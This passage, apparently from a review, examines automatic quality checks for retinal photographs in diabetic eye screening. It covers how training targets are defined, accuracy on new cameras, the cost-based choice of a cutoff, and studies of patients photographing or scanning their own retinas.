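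A simple version of this target is misleading because most photographs are of healthy eyes. Suppose 5% of eyes have referable disease and every photograph is completely black. Software that always answered "no disease" would be right about 95% of the photographs, so the target would mark those photographs as good enough.

EyeQ shows a milder form of this effect. Fu and colleagues tested three disease-detection networks, which were 90 to 92% accurate on photographs labelled "Good" and 88 to 91% accurate on those labelled "Reject". A check trained to predict these networks' mistakes would accept most of the photographs that the experts had rejected. But the disease labels for the "Reject" photographs came from those same poor photographs, so missing a lesion that the grader could not see either did not count as a mistake.

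Lee and colleagues also compared disease detection across quality levels, but their paper gives conflicting results. Accuracy for good, medium and bad photographs is 78%, 63% and 55% in the text, but 74%, 48% and 55% in a table. If the table is right, medium photographs were harder to grade than bad ones.

Pairs of photographs of the same eye are more informative, because the better one can show what is not visible in the worse one. Dai and colleagues photographed 1,294 people over 65 without eye drops and took a second picture whenever DeepDR rated the first inadequate, which happened 1,487 times. With the second pictures, the area under the curve for detecting mild retinopathy rose from 0.880 to 0.933. For proliferative retinopathy it rose only from 0.934 to 0.942, which could be due to chance. Poor image quality therefore seems to impair detection more when the lesions are small, so the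 target should depend on the disease the programme is meant to find.

The training target closest to the Scottish definition would use only eyes known to have referable disease and record whether a grader missed it in each photograph. Such eyes are uncommon, and developers would need another examination to confirm the disease. They could produce more examples by blurring or darkening clear photographs of diseased eyes, although artificial faults may not look like those that patients produce.

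### When the verdict depends on more than quality

In Scotland, a photograph that shows referable disease never fails the quality check, so two equally hazy photographs can have opposite labels. A network that detects only haze cannot learn this difference.

EyeQ labels cause the opposite problem, because Fu and colleagues required photographs to be good enough for diagnosing eye disease in general. A photograph with obvious diabetic damage was still labelled "Reject" if, for example, the disc was too unclear to check for glaucoma. The counts below combine the training and test photographs.

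| Diabetic retinopathy label | Photographs | Labelled "Reject" | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20,601 | 3,739 | 18% |
| Mild | 2,309 | 262 | 11% |
| Moderate | 4,453 | 995 | 22% |
| Severe | 781 | 191 | 24% |
| Proliferative | 648 | 353 | 54% |

If the severe and proliferative labels reflect what graders saw in these photographs, all 544 rejected photographs with those labels, about a tenth of the "Reject" class, would count as adequate under Scotland's rules. A network trained on EyeQ would learn to reject more than half of the photographs showing proliferative retinopathy, the stage that needs the most urgent referral.

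It is probably safest to assess quality and disease separately. One model, trained only on visibility, would assess quality, and another would look for referable disease in every photograph, including those the quality model rejected. A fixed rule would then send any photograph with suspected referable disease to a grader. However, the disease model is likely to raise more false alarms on hazy photographs.

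iGradingM avoids this problem by not searching for disease in photographs that fail its quality test. It passes those patients to human graders, who can apply the exception themselves. A check used at home could do the same only if it also sent the refused photographs to a grader.

Graders must judge all of an eye's photographs together. A developer who copied the eye's overall verdict onto each photograph would therefore label some blurred ones "adequate" because a sharper photograph of the same eye had made up for them.

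Scores for single photographs cannot reproduce the combined verdict either. Suppose one photograph shows 80% of the area that the Irish programme needs and another shows 75%. If haze hides different parts in each, the pair could show the whole area. If everything hidden in the first is also hidden in the second, the pair shows only 80%, below the Irish limit of 85%, even though the two scores are the same as before.

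Maps of visible retina can separate the two cases. The software would align the photographs by their blood vessels, mark every area that is clear in at least one of them, and apply the programme's rule to the combined map. The developer could then compare the result with the grader's verdict on the whole eye, without having to make up a verdict for each photograph. If the software updated the map after each photograph, the map would also show whether the next one needs to repeat the whole view or only fill a gap.

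iGradingM handles photographs of the same eye more simply, by accepting the eye if any one photograph is adequate. This suits Scotland, where a single photograph should show everything the grader needs. In Ireland it would wrongly fail an eye whose photographs are adequate only in combination.

### What each target loses

The table matches each clinical rule with the most suitable target and the main information or protection that the conversion loses.

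| Clinical rule | Possible training target | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The disc and fovea are far enough from the edge | Positions of the disc and fovea, measured in DD | A verdict when haze hides a landmark |
| Small vessels near the fovea are visible | Length of visible vessels, or ordered levels of clarity | Faults away from the macula, and the difference between blur and blocked vessels |
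| Enough of the retina is clear | Map of visible retina | The greater importance of the macula, unless the developer adds weights |
| Disease would be seen if present | Whether a grader misses known disease in the photograph | Most of the available photographs, because few eyes have confirmed disease |
| Visible referable disease makes a photograph adequate | Separate disease detector, combined with the quality check by a fixed rule | The simplicity of a check that judges only quality |
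| Graders judge all photographs of an eye together | One verdict per eye, based on combined maps | A label showing which photograph was at fault |

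## How accurate are automatic quality checks, and how strict should they be?

On photographs like those used in their development, automatic quality checks catch roughly 80 to 95% of ungradable photographs and reject roughly 5 to 25% of gradable ones. Their accuracy varies much more on photographs from other cameras and programmes. How strict a check should be depends on how common bad photographs are, the consequences of each kind of mistake and how likely a retake is to work. Staff took the photographs in the clinical studies described here, so the figures for home use are worked examples rather than measurements.

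### Hand-held photographs in India

Nderitu and colleagues built a quality check for SMART India, a house-to-house study in which field workers photographed people's retinas with a hand-held camera and without eye drops. The workers practised under observation and had a week of intensive training. The team wanted the check to prompt the workers to take another picture on the spot.

A photograph was gradable if less than half of it was hidden or badly exposed, less than half was blurred and the whole optic disc was in the picture. One ophthalmologist, whose verdicts were treated as correct, applied this rule to 3,261 photographs and judged 825 (25%) ungradable.

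The team used a small network (48 megabytes) so that it could run on a portable device. It takes 38 milliseconds to give a photograph a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the photograph is more likely to be gradable. The team trained it on four-fifths of the patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every patient had been in the test group once. The table shows the results at three cutoffs, along with those of a second ophthalmologist.

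| Judge | Ungradable photographs caught (of 825) | Gradable photographs refused (of 2,436) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software, strict cutoff (0.50) | 759 (92%) | 554 (23%) |
| Software, middle cutoff (0.23) | 686 (83%) | 267 (11%) |
| Software, lenient cutoff (0.15) | 640 (78%) | 195 (8%) |
| Second ophthalmologist | 544 (66%) | 215 (9%) |

The paper's text gives 88% for the middle cutoff, but its counts come to 83%.

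At the lenient cutoff, the software did better than the second ophthalmologist on both measures, but it had the advantage of being trained on the first ophthalmologist's labels.

The check may also perform worse in the field than it did in the study. The team left out the 11.5% of eyes without two matching verdicts from the study's original graders, which probably removed many borderline cases. It also had no photographs from outside SMART India to test on. A network with seven times as many parameters did only slightly better, with an area under the curve of 0.95 instead of 0.93, so a larger network would not solve these problems.

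### A camera that maps the visible retina

The check in the Verily camera caught 20 of 21 ungradable photographs. Because there were so few ungradable photographs, the check's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%.

The software first estimates, pixel by pixel, where the retina is clearly visible, and then reduces this map to one score, which doesn't show where a photograph is poor. Haze over the macula affects the score no more than the same amount of haze near the edge, unless the score gives the macula extra weight, which Silvestrini and colleagues do not mention.

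The check refused 50 photographs, and 30 of these refusals (60%) were false alarms, partly because only 6% of all the photographs were ungradable. If a quarter had been ungradable, as in SMART India, about 23% of refusals would have been false alarms at the same error rates.

Silvestrini and colleagues argue that the false alarms may matter little in practice because retaking a photograph is quick, but the design of their study weakens this argument. For each eye, graders saw only the first photograph that the check had accepted, or the last one taken if it had accepted none. The 30 false alarms were therefore eyes for which the check had rejected every photograph. Operators decided how many photographs to take, up to three, so some of these eyes may have had no retakes left. A clinic that relied on the check alone would have sent 30 of 343 eyes for another examination even though a grader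 could have used the photographs.

The same design leaves out any photograph that the check refused and the operator then replaced with an accepted one. The study therefore cannot show how often the check refuses a good first attempt, which determines how many extra flashes patients receive.

### Choosing the cutoff

Nderitu and colleagues set their cutoffs by statistical rules. The strict cutoff is the default of 0.5. The middle one gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of gradable photographs that the check accepts. The lenient one comes closest to balancing two measures of accuracy, precision and recall. None of these rules is based on the consequences of mistakes.

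A developer can include the costs directly. Let *p* be the share of photographs that are ungradable, *M* the cost of missing one and *R* the cost of a needless retake. The average cost of mistakes per photograph is then:

cost = *p* × (share of ungradable photographs accepted) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (share of gradable photographs refused) × *R*

A stricter cutoff misses fewer ungradable photographs but refuses more gradable ones. In SMART India, moving from the lenient to the middle cutoff catches 46 more ungradable photographs and refuses 72 more gradable ones, or about 1.6 needless retakes per extra catch. Moving from the middle to the strict cutoff catches another 73 and refuses another 287, or about 3.9 per extra catch. The strict cutoff is therefore worth using only if missing an ungradable photograph is more than about four times as bad as a needless retake.

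The balance between needless retakes and missed bad photographs is different in other settings. In an invented example, clinic staff use eye drops and a tabletop camera, and 5% of photographs are ungradable. A needless retake takes less than a minute, but a missed bad photograph means another appointment, so one miss counts as much as 20 needless retakes.

At home, 40% of photographs are ungradable. A miss matters less there because the person can try again the next day without travelling, and a needless retake matters more because nobody is there to help. A miss therefore counts as much as only five needless retakes. The table shows the SMART India error rates applied to 1,000 photographs in each setting, with weighted totals calculated before rounding.

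| Setting and cutoff | Bad photographs missed | Needless retakes | Total cost, in needless retakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinic, lenient | 11 | 76 | 300 |
| Clinic, middle | 8 | 104 | **273** |
| Clinic, strict | 4 | 216 | 296 |
| Home, lenient | 90 | 48 | 497 |
| Home, middle | 67 | 66 | 403 |
| Home, strict | 32 | 136 | **296** |

The middle cutoff is cheapest in the clinic, but the strict one is cheapest at home. Each bad photograph that the check misses matters less at home, but there are eight times as many bad photographs to catch.

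This calculation assumes that a retake always replaces a bad photograph with a good one. Suppose retakes at home work only one time in four. Each bad photograph caught then saves an average of 1.25 (a quarter of 5), but the retake adds 1, so the gain is only 0.25. The lenient cutoff then has the lowest total of the three, but it is barely better than having no check.

Repeated false rejections also do more harm than single ones. Nderitu and colleagues warn that if the cutoff is too strict, field workers may be unable to get an accepted photograph of either eye, and the person will go to hospital unnecessarily. At the strict cutoff, the software rejects 23% of gradable photographs. If each attempt were independent, it would reject three gradable photographs in a row only about 1% of the time. But slight haze in a person's lens affects every photograph, so the true figure is between 1% and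 23%.

The rule behind the middle cutoff adds sensitivity to specificity, which implicitly treats one missed bad photograph as equivalent to (1 − *p*)/*p* needless retakes. That is about 3 retakes in SMART India, 19 in the invented clinic and 1.5 in the home example. A developer who uses this rule decides how to weigh the two errors without discussing it with the clinic or its patients.

If the software gives a reliable probability that a photograph is ungradable, a simpler rule is to ask for a retake when that probability is above *R*/(*R* + *M*), which is about 5% in the clinic and 17% at home. The software would still refuse more photographs at home despite the higher threshold, because a blurry photograph taken there is more likely to be truly ungradable than a similar one from a well-run clinic.

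A network's raw scores are often poor estimates of probability. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, adjusted the scores of a quality check for a Spanish hospital to match the observed frequencies, which reduced the average gap from about 11 percentage points to 1. An adjustment based on hospital photographs would need to be repeated for photographs taken at home, where *p* is different.

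### What an accepted photograph means

The share of bad photographs also changes how far a user can trust each answer. The next table applies the error rates of the middle SMART India cutoff to three shares.

| Share of photographs that are ungradable | Retake requests that are justified | Accepted photographs that are ungradable |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 29% | 1% |
| 25% | 72% | 6% |
| 40% | 83% | 11% |

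When bad photographs are common, a request for a retake is usually right, but accepted photographs are more likely to be ungradable. About one in nine accepted photographs would be ungradable in the home example, compared with one in a hundred in the clinic. The strict cutoff would reduce the home figure only to about 6%, so a grader would still need to be able to reject photographs that the check accepted.

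These figures are valid only if the error rates stay the same when the share of bad photographs changes. That is doubtful for home use, because novices may take photographs with faults that were rare in the training set, such as showing only an eyelid.

### What poor photographs do to disease-detecting software

Missing a bad photograph does more harm if software, rather than a person, then checks it for disease. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* describes a test of EVisionAI, which detects retinopathy, on 1,748 people with type 2 diabetes in a rural Chinese county. Staff took two photographs of each eye, using eye drops when safe, and ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. The software detected 90.6% of eyes with retinopathy and correctly cleared 99.0% of those without it.

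Its sensitivity was 81.0% for eyes with the least clear photographs of the disc and 87.5% for eyes with the least clear photographs of the macula. Moderate loss of clarity made no noticeable difference. The next table gives the results separately for early and sight-threatening disease, using the average clarity of the two photographs.

| Eyes | Early retinopathy detected | Sight-threatening retinopathy detected |
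|---|---:|---:|
| Upper three clarity levels | 256 of 326 (78.5%) | 153 of 154 (99.4%) |
| Lowest clarity level | 50 of 65 (76.9%) | 38 of 41 (92.7%) |
| No, mild or moderate tessellation | 289 of 362 (79.8%) | 180 of 184 (97.8%) |
| Severe tessellation | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |

Poor clarity made little difference to the detection of early disease, because the software missed about a fifth of eyes with early disease even in clear photographs. It missed sight-threatening disease in three eyes among the least clear photographs and one among the rest, too few to measure the effect of clarity precisely. All of these eyes had severe degeneration of the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. The clouded gel hid haemorrhages, or the software marked it as deposits from leaking vessels.

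Tessellation is a pattern of deeper blood vessels that shows through the retina, often in long or ageing eyes. It can make tiny lesions hard to pick out, but a quality check should accept the photograph because the pattern is a feature of the eye and a retake would not change it. Quality checks therefore cannot screen out every photograph on which disease-detecting software performs badly.

The study probably understates the harm from poor photographs. It excluded 104 eyes whose photographs were too poor to grade. The ophthalmologists also worked from the same photographs as the software, so a lesion that did not show in the photographs counted as no disease.

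In this study, poor clarity caused missed disease but hardly any false alarms. Pinto and colleagues note that the Spanish hospital's disease detector can also return a negative result when the retina is barely visible. A person whose bad photograph got past the quality check could therefore receive a false all-clear, which is a strong reason to set *M* high. The Spanish system reduces this risk by referring anyone whose macular photograph fails the quality check, whatever the disease detector finds.

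### New cameras and new definitions

Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, tested how well disease-detecting software works on photographs from a camera not used in its training. The software was trained on photographs taken with a Canon desktop camera and tested on others taken with a Nikon, all from the same Brazilian collection. It detected diabetic retinopathy about equally well on both, with an area under the curve of 0.940 for the Canon and 0.946 for the Nikon. For haemorrhages, the area under the curve fell from 0.804 to 0.569, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the estimates are imprecise.

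For grading the severity of retinopathy, the version that agreed best with graders on Canon photographs had a weighted kappa of 0.69 on those but only 0.53 on Nikon photographs. Another version had a kappa of 0.66 on Canon photographs and 0.72 on Nikon ones, so a developer who had only Canon photographs would have chosen the version that did worse on Nikon ones.

The two cameras also differed in their faults. Graders judged 18.6% of Nikon photographs inadequate, compared with 8.8% of Canon ones. The difference was mainly in framing, which was inadequate in 15.8% of Nikon photographs and 4.8% of Canon ones. Blur was slightly less common on the Nikon. A quality check trained on the Canon photographs would have few examples of bad framing to learn from, though the fault is about three times as common in the Nikon photographs. Tang could not separate the effect of the camera from that of photograph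 quality.

Quality checks can fail on photographs from outside the collection they were trained on. Wang and colleagues compared ten methods, including AutoMorph, a free program whose quality check was trained on the EyeQ collection. One of the test collections has 194 photographs, 69 of them bad, which are rectangular and lack the usual dark border around a circular image. AutoMorph's published scores on this collection match those of software that accepts every photograph.

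Of ten methods tested on 5,164 smartphone photographs, about 95% of them gradable, AutoMorph was the best at ranking good photographs above bad ones, with an area under the curve of 0.937. But its other scores imply that it rejected about half of the gradable photographs, so its cutoff was far too strict for these photographs.

Pinto and colleagues found a similar problem with their check, part of the NaIA-RD system at a hospital in Navarre. The check accepts a macular photograph if at least 80% of the retina is visible. The team chose this cutoff using photographs from the hospital and applied it unchanged to other collections.

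| Photographs | Area under the curve | Ungradable caught | Gradable refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The hospital's own, used to choose the cutoff | 0.982 | 86% | 4% |
| OIA-DDR, from 147 hospitals and 42 camera models | 0.928 | 100% | 38% |
| EyeQ | 0.938 | 87% | 14% |
| 489 eyes from the hospital, labelled by three ophthalmologists | 0.754 | 53% | 3% |

On OIA-DDR, about four in five refusals were needless. That collection was designed for grading retinopathy, so a photograph counts as gradable if a grader gave it a severity grade. Many such photographs may show less than 80% of the retina. In the last row, only 15 eyes were ungradable, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from 27% to 80%.

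Wang and colleagues argue that modern networks work fairly well with a new camera or new lighting but badly with a new definition of quality. The OIA-DDR result is consistent with this view but does not prove it, because the cameras and the definition changed together. Whichever change caused the loss of accuracy, choosing a new cutoff with a sample of local photographs may recover much of it, provided that the software still ranks those photographs well by quality. A new cutoff would not have fixed AutoMorph's results on the rectangular photographs, where its ranking was worse than chance.

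What counts as ungradable can also shift within one programme. In Navarre, NaIA-RD classed 12.2% of screening visits as ungradable in 2019 and 20.9% in 2021. The family doctors who graded the photographs began looking for disease in ones they would previously have rejected, so they did not refer more people and the ophthalmologists were not overwhelmed. Pinto and colleagues suggest that a check with an adjustable cutoff could adapt in the same way. But relaxing the standard because clinics are busy raises the risk of missed disease, so a programme would need to decide on such a change openly.

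### When checks disagree about the same photographs

Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, applied four free quality checks to the same 203,493 photographs without adjusting the cutoffs. Staff had taken the photographs without eye drops for a national health study.

| Quality check | Photographs accepted |
|---|---:|
| RetiRatey | 87.1% |
| Fundus Image Toolbox | 76.6% |
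| AutoMorph | 75.9% |
| VascX | 74.4% |
| All four | 68.2% |

A clinic using one of these checks at the camera would have asked for retakes of 13% to 26% of the photographs, depending on the check. RetiRatey accepted about 38,000 photographs that at least one of the others rejected. In a sample of 100 photographs that five experts also rated, RetiRatey's scores matched the experts' ratings least closely, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.80 to 0.89 for the others. RetiRatey, the most lenient check, therefore differed from the others in how it ranked the photographs as well as in its cutoff.

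In the German study, the share of gradable photographs fell from 80–90% in people under 40 to 41% in the oldest group. The best cutoff may therefore differ between a user aged 35 and one aged 70. Bad photographs are more common among older users, which favours a stricter check, but more of the faults come from the eye itself, so a retake is less likely to help.

Some products reject almost no images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compares three AI products on the same 500 eyes in India, 16 of which were ungradable by the reference standard. Two products accepted all 500, and one of these reported retinopathy in 446 eyes, compared with 133 by the reference standard. The third product rejected 31 eyes, about twice as many as were ungradable.

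### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can judge quality without any labelled retinal photographs. Mihai and Groza give such a model a photograph and two captions, one for a blurry picture and one for a sharp one, and see which matches better. They use a second pair to check whether the optic disc and blood vessels are clearly visible. A developer can change the standard by rewriting a caption, but a word such as "sharp" is much vaguer than a rule about third-generation vessels.

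*Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on multiple-choice questions about the quality of medical images. Retinal photographs were one of five image types, along with scans, endoscopy and tissue slides, so the scores may not hold for retinal photographs alone. The table gives the overall results and the results for two question types that matter for a quality check.

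| Who answered | All questions | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image is clear | Naming the fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human experts | 82.5% | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 82.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 64.4% | 68.0% |
| People without medical expertise | 62.5% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Random guessing | 37.9% | 50.0% | 28.5% |

The models had no special training for the task, and stronger ones have appeared since. On average, 56% of the tested models' answers were correct for images with mild faults, compared with 67% for severe faults and 72% for images with no fault. Mildly degraded photographs are also closest to any cutoff. GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5 at deciding whether an image had a fault but better at naming it. People taking their own photographs without help need to know both whether there is a fault and what it is.

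## Can people photograph their own retinas well enough?

With a helper or a self-aligning camera, people can take photographs of their own retinas that are about as gradable as those staff take. Nobody appears to have published a study of people taking colour retinal photographs alone at home. The nearest evidence comes from optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which some patients already take at home.

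Success rates for self-taken photographs mean little unless you know how much help people had. In facilitated capture, the person operates the camera, but someone steps in if they have trouble. In unaided capture, nobody steps in, although staff have usually set up the camera and may be nearby. At home there are no staff, and the person may also have to darken the room and decide when to give up.

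### Why it is hard to line up your own eye

A photographer can see on a screen when the camera drifts off the pupil, but the patient usually can't tell. Light from the target the patient looks at passes through only one point of the pupil, while the camera collects light from the whole pupil, so the target can look clear even when the iris blocks part of the picture.

*eyeSelfie gives patients control over retinal imaging* (2015) describes a prototype from the MIT Media Lab that shows the user a pattern of light that changes with small eye movements. A user who is only partly aligned sees part of the pattern, which shows them which way to move. Karin Roesch, one of the developers, said that people had previously managed to photograph their own retinas only by luck. In the studies since then, either a helper has corrected the patient's position or the camera has found the pupil automatically.

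### Sixty patients with a hand-held camera

The most detailed test of self-taken colour photographs is a 2021 study of "selfie fundus imaging", which doctors ran at a hospital over two months of a COVID-19 lockdown. They recruited 60 people with diabetes (average age 52) and widened their pupils with three rounds of eye drops. The hand-held camera, built around a smartphone, needs a pupil at least 5 mm wide.

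Each patient watched a training video of two to five minutes and then a mock demonstration. The patient sat with an elbow on the table, held the camera in both hands about four inches from the eye, and slowly moved it closer. When the camera detected the red glow of light reflected from the retina, it automatically took a series of pictures. The team kept the best picture from each series for grading. A technician also photographed the same eyes with both the same hand-held camera and a desktop one.

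| Who took the photographs | Camera | Ungradable |
|---|---|---:|
| Patient | Hand-held | 7 of 120 (5.8%) |
| Technician | Hand-held | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
| Technician | Desktop | About 3% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower failure rate for the patients, 2%. Of the 120 photographs, 108 were well centred, 9 were off-centre and 3 were too far off-centre to grade. The abstract counts only those 3 as failures, but according to the results section, graders could use only 5 of the 9 off-centre photographs. Adding the other 4 gives 7 failures, or 5.8%, and leaves 113 gradable photographs. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

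These are results for facilitated capture. Only 27 of the 60 patients (45%) took a well-centred photograph without any difficulty. The others had a variety of problems, and some had more than one:

- 16 needed something to look at, so an assistant held up a fingertip
- 7 had drooping eyelids that someone had to lift, and another 4 were so sensitive to light that they needed reassurance and help keeping their eyes open
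- 5 had a hazy eye that was difficult to focus on, and 4 could not focus for no reason that the team could identify
- 3 were too weak to grip the camera without support
- 2 had a frozen shoulder and 1 had a stiff neck, which made it hard to position the camera

Some patients who took their photographs quickly still had help. The paper reports that 49 patients finished within a minute and that the 11 slower ones had help, such as a steadied forearm. But at least 16 patients needed help, so at least five of the fast ones must have had it too.

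The study can't show how the other 33 patients would have done alone. Some would probably have taken an off-centre photograph that a grader could still use, so 45% is a minimum for unaided success among people like these. The patients were also easier to photograph than most people who attend screening. The team recruited only people with clear eyes, good vision and a steady gaze, and excluded anyone with cataract. The exclusions and the drops largely removed two major causes of failure, cataract and small pupils.

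The selfies agreed with the desktop photographs on the severity of retinopathy 85.9% of the time, and with the technician's hand-held photographs 95.8% of the time. Most of the disagreement with the desktop photographs therefore seems to come from the hand-held camera rather than from who is holding it. Nearly all of the patients had retinopathy, so the study provides little evidence on whether a selfie can safely rule it out.

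### Cameras that align themselves

Fully automatic cameras remove much of the handling. At community screening sites in Shanghai, the person sits down at a tabletop camera and presses "Start". The camera then finds each pupil, moves its lens into position, focuses, takes the photograph and checks its quality, while a recorded voice tells the person what is happening.

*Service Quality and Residents' Preferences for Facilitated Self-Service Fundus Disease Screening* (Lin, Ma and colleagues) compared 176 residents who used this camera in 2022 with 182 at a neighbouring site, where an optometrist operated a version with the same optics. An ophthalmologist judged the quality of the photographs without knowing which group each came from.

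| | Self-service | Optometrist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eyes with a high-quality photograph | 268 of 352 (76.1%) | 274 of 364 (75.3%) |
| Average time per person | 81 seconds | 78 seconds |

The self-service camera could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 percentage points worse than the optometrist to 7 points better. The team did not assign people to the sites at random, although the two groups were similar in age and sex. The average age was about 65, and any adult resident could take part, so the test was closer to real screening than the selfie study. About a quarter of eyes failed in each group, which suggests that the eyes and the camera caused most of the failures.

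Another Shanghai study, *Evaluating imaging repeatability of fully self-service fundus photography*, tested whether the camera gives consistent results. Researchers photographed 65 people twice within five minutes, 34 with the self-service mode and 31 with an operator. Software measured features such as vessel width and optic disc size. Most measurements varied by less than 10% between the two photographs, with no clear difference between the groups. None of the 65 had cataract or any other condition that might spoil a photograph, so the study does not show how often the camera fails in ordinary use.

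Although the self-service photographs were good, most people who used the camera still preferred an optometrist. Lin and colleagues showed residents a video of both methods and asked which they would choose next time. Among those who had just used the self-service camera, 68% chose an optometrist, 11% self-service, 11% either and 10% neither. People who distrusted the self-service results were more likely to refuse both.

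An Australian trial went further in removing the operator. Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, screened 863 people with an automated camera and without eye drops. Participants photographed their own eyes while waiting for medical appointments, according to the Centre for Eye Research Australia's *AI scans accurately detect diabetic eye disease in Australian trial*. A registry entry that appears to cover the trial, ANZCTR's *Artificial intelligence system for opportunistic screen of common eye diseases*, describes a system that needs no operator or training and uses recorded instructions instead of help from staff.

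Human graders called 15.6% of the images ungradable, close to the median of 13.8% in the Welsh review's six studies of photography without drops. In an earlier study at similar Australian clinics, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, 33 of 236 people (14%) had ungradable or missing images. Small pupils accounted for 21 of these cases, cataract for 7 and poor fixation for 2. If the causes were similar in the later trial, better instructions alone would not have made many more of its photographs gradable.

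The software in the later trial marked only 13.4% of images as ungradable, while graders rejected 15.6%, so the software caught at most 86% of those the graders rejected. CERA lists image quality among the things that need to improve.

### The Hong Kong trial

The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) has tested a cheaper, portable camera that also guides people by voice. *Acceptability, applicability, and cost-utility of artificial-intelligence-powered low-cost portable fundus camera* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports on 316 people, with an average age of 61, at an optometry clinic and two optical shops. The success rate without active assistance was 89%.

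Staff watched each person who used the camera "without active assistance" and helped if necessary, according to PolyU's information sheet for participants, *AI-powered low-cost portable fundus camera to deliver diabetic retinopathy screening*. The trial also excluded people whose physical disabilities prevented them from using the camera. Completing the test may not mean that a participant produced a photograph a grader could use.

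The published results seem to cover only the first part of a larger plan, and results from the remaining clinics do not appear to be out yet. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Powered DIY Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists up to 500 people in three types of clinic and shows the trial as still enrolling. Another copy of the entry, Tundra Space's *AI-powered Low-cost Portable Fundus Camera to Deliver Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, gives a start date of March 2025 and a planned finish in July 2025. But in June 2024 PolyU (2024) had already announced a test on 320 people, so the 316 people in the published results probably took part before the registered start. Registration after the fact gives less protection against selective reporting, although the information sheet did list unaided success among the outcomes the team would measure.

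Of the 61 people the team later interviewed, 80% were willing to use the camera again. Residents in Shanghai responded much less favorably, but they were choosing between the machine and an optometrist.

| Study | Camera and help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie study | Hand-held, with drops and a helper | 5.8% of photographs ungradable |
| Lin and colleagues | Self-aligning, without drops, at a screening site | 23.9% of eyes had no high-quality photograph |
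| Joseph and colleagues | Automated, without drops, voice instructions in a waiting room | 15.6% of images ungradable |
| Chen and colleagues | Portable, voice instructions, staff watching | 11% did not succeed without active help |

The selfie study's low failure rate doesn't show that the hand-held camera is the best choice, because its patients had clear eyes and wide pupils, while the other studies admitted a broader mix of people. Comparisons between patients and staff using the same camera are more useful. In both the selfie study and the Shanghai study, patients did almost as well as the professionals, but no patient in either study was on their own. Fifteen lay users tested Verily's camera without a technician, but Silvestrini and colleagues report the users' opinions of the camera, not the quality of their photographs.

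### Scanning at home with OCT

People have used Scanly, an OCT device made by Notal Vision, without supervision for weeks at a time. It is for patients with wet age-related macular degeneration, in which fluid leaks into or under the central retina. Its scans show the doctor whether fluid has returned between treatments.

The main trial, by Heier, Holekamp and colleagues (2025), enrolled 180 patients from seven American practices. Retinal Physician, a trade magazine, reports that a courier delivered the device and that patients scanned themselves daily for five weeks without prior training. With minimal telephone support, 173 patients (96.1%) managed to take scans. In about 86% of cases, the home and clinic scans agreed on whether there were signs of fluid.

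The 96.1% is a percentage of people, and the success rate for individual scans is lower. *Visual Field Examinations for Retinal Diseases*, a 2025 review, cites a smaller home study in which 86.5% of 2,304 scans met the quality criteria. An occasional bad scan does little harm when a patient scans every day, because the next day's scan may succeed. Someone who takes one set of photographs a year has no such second chance unless the camera prompts an immediate retake.

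The users were also a selected group. *Home OCT Monitoring as a Safety Net for Early Detection*, a 2026 analysis of three home studies, describes patients who were already diagnosed and receiving regular treatment. When the device entered routine use after its 2024 US authorisation, Kapil Kapoor, a surgeon who had worked on the main trial, began with patients he expected to be adaptable. He told Retinal Physician that the device was so easy to use that he could probably have prescribed it to almost anybody.

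### One hundred veterans

A less selected group did much worse with a different device, SightSync, a prototype for shared use in places such as pharmacies and nursing homes. Dogan, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding Access to Retinal Imaging Through Patient-Operated Optical Coherence Tomography*, recruited 100 consecutive patients in the waiting room of a veterans' eye clinic in Cleveland, Ohio. They gave each person step-by-step instructions and then little further help.

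Eighteen people never completed an attempt. Some did not want to wait or had to leave for their appointment, and others could not get into position because of limited mobility or cognitive problems. The remaining 82 people scanned 118 of their 164 eyes successfully (72%), after an average of 2.3 attempts. Across all 100 people, the success rate was 59%. About half of the 82 got a usable scan of both eyes.

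The paper's percentages imply that 67 people scanned at least one eye and 42 scanned both, which would total 109 eyes, not 118.

Scans commonly failed because people could not keep looking at the small red target, sat too close to or too far from the sensor, or misunderstood the instructions, all problems a retinal photographer would recognize. Age and eyesight made no clear difference, though the groups were too small to rule one out. People with diabetic retinopathy were less likely to scan both eyes successfully, which is discouraging for diabetic screening.

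The failed scans also change the device's accuracy. Among good scans, it identified 70.7% of eyes that needed a specialist (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 76.2% of the others (specificity). Dogan and colleagues recalculated these figures on the assumption that every failed scan leads to a referral, and report a sensitivity of 50.9% and a specificity of 54.9%. The specificity is right, because if 28% of scans fail, only 72% of the 76.2% can be cleared. But the sensitivity can't be 50.9%, because referring more people never lowers it. That figure is 72% of 70.7%, which counts every diseased eye with a failed scan as missed.

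If those eyes are referred, and failures are equally common in diseased and healthy eyes, sensitivity rises to about 79% (50.9% + 28%), but about 45% of the eyes that do not need a specialist are also referred. Failed self-taken photographs would likewise raise both sensitivity and unnecessary referrals in a screening programme that refers every failure.

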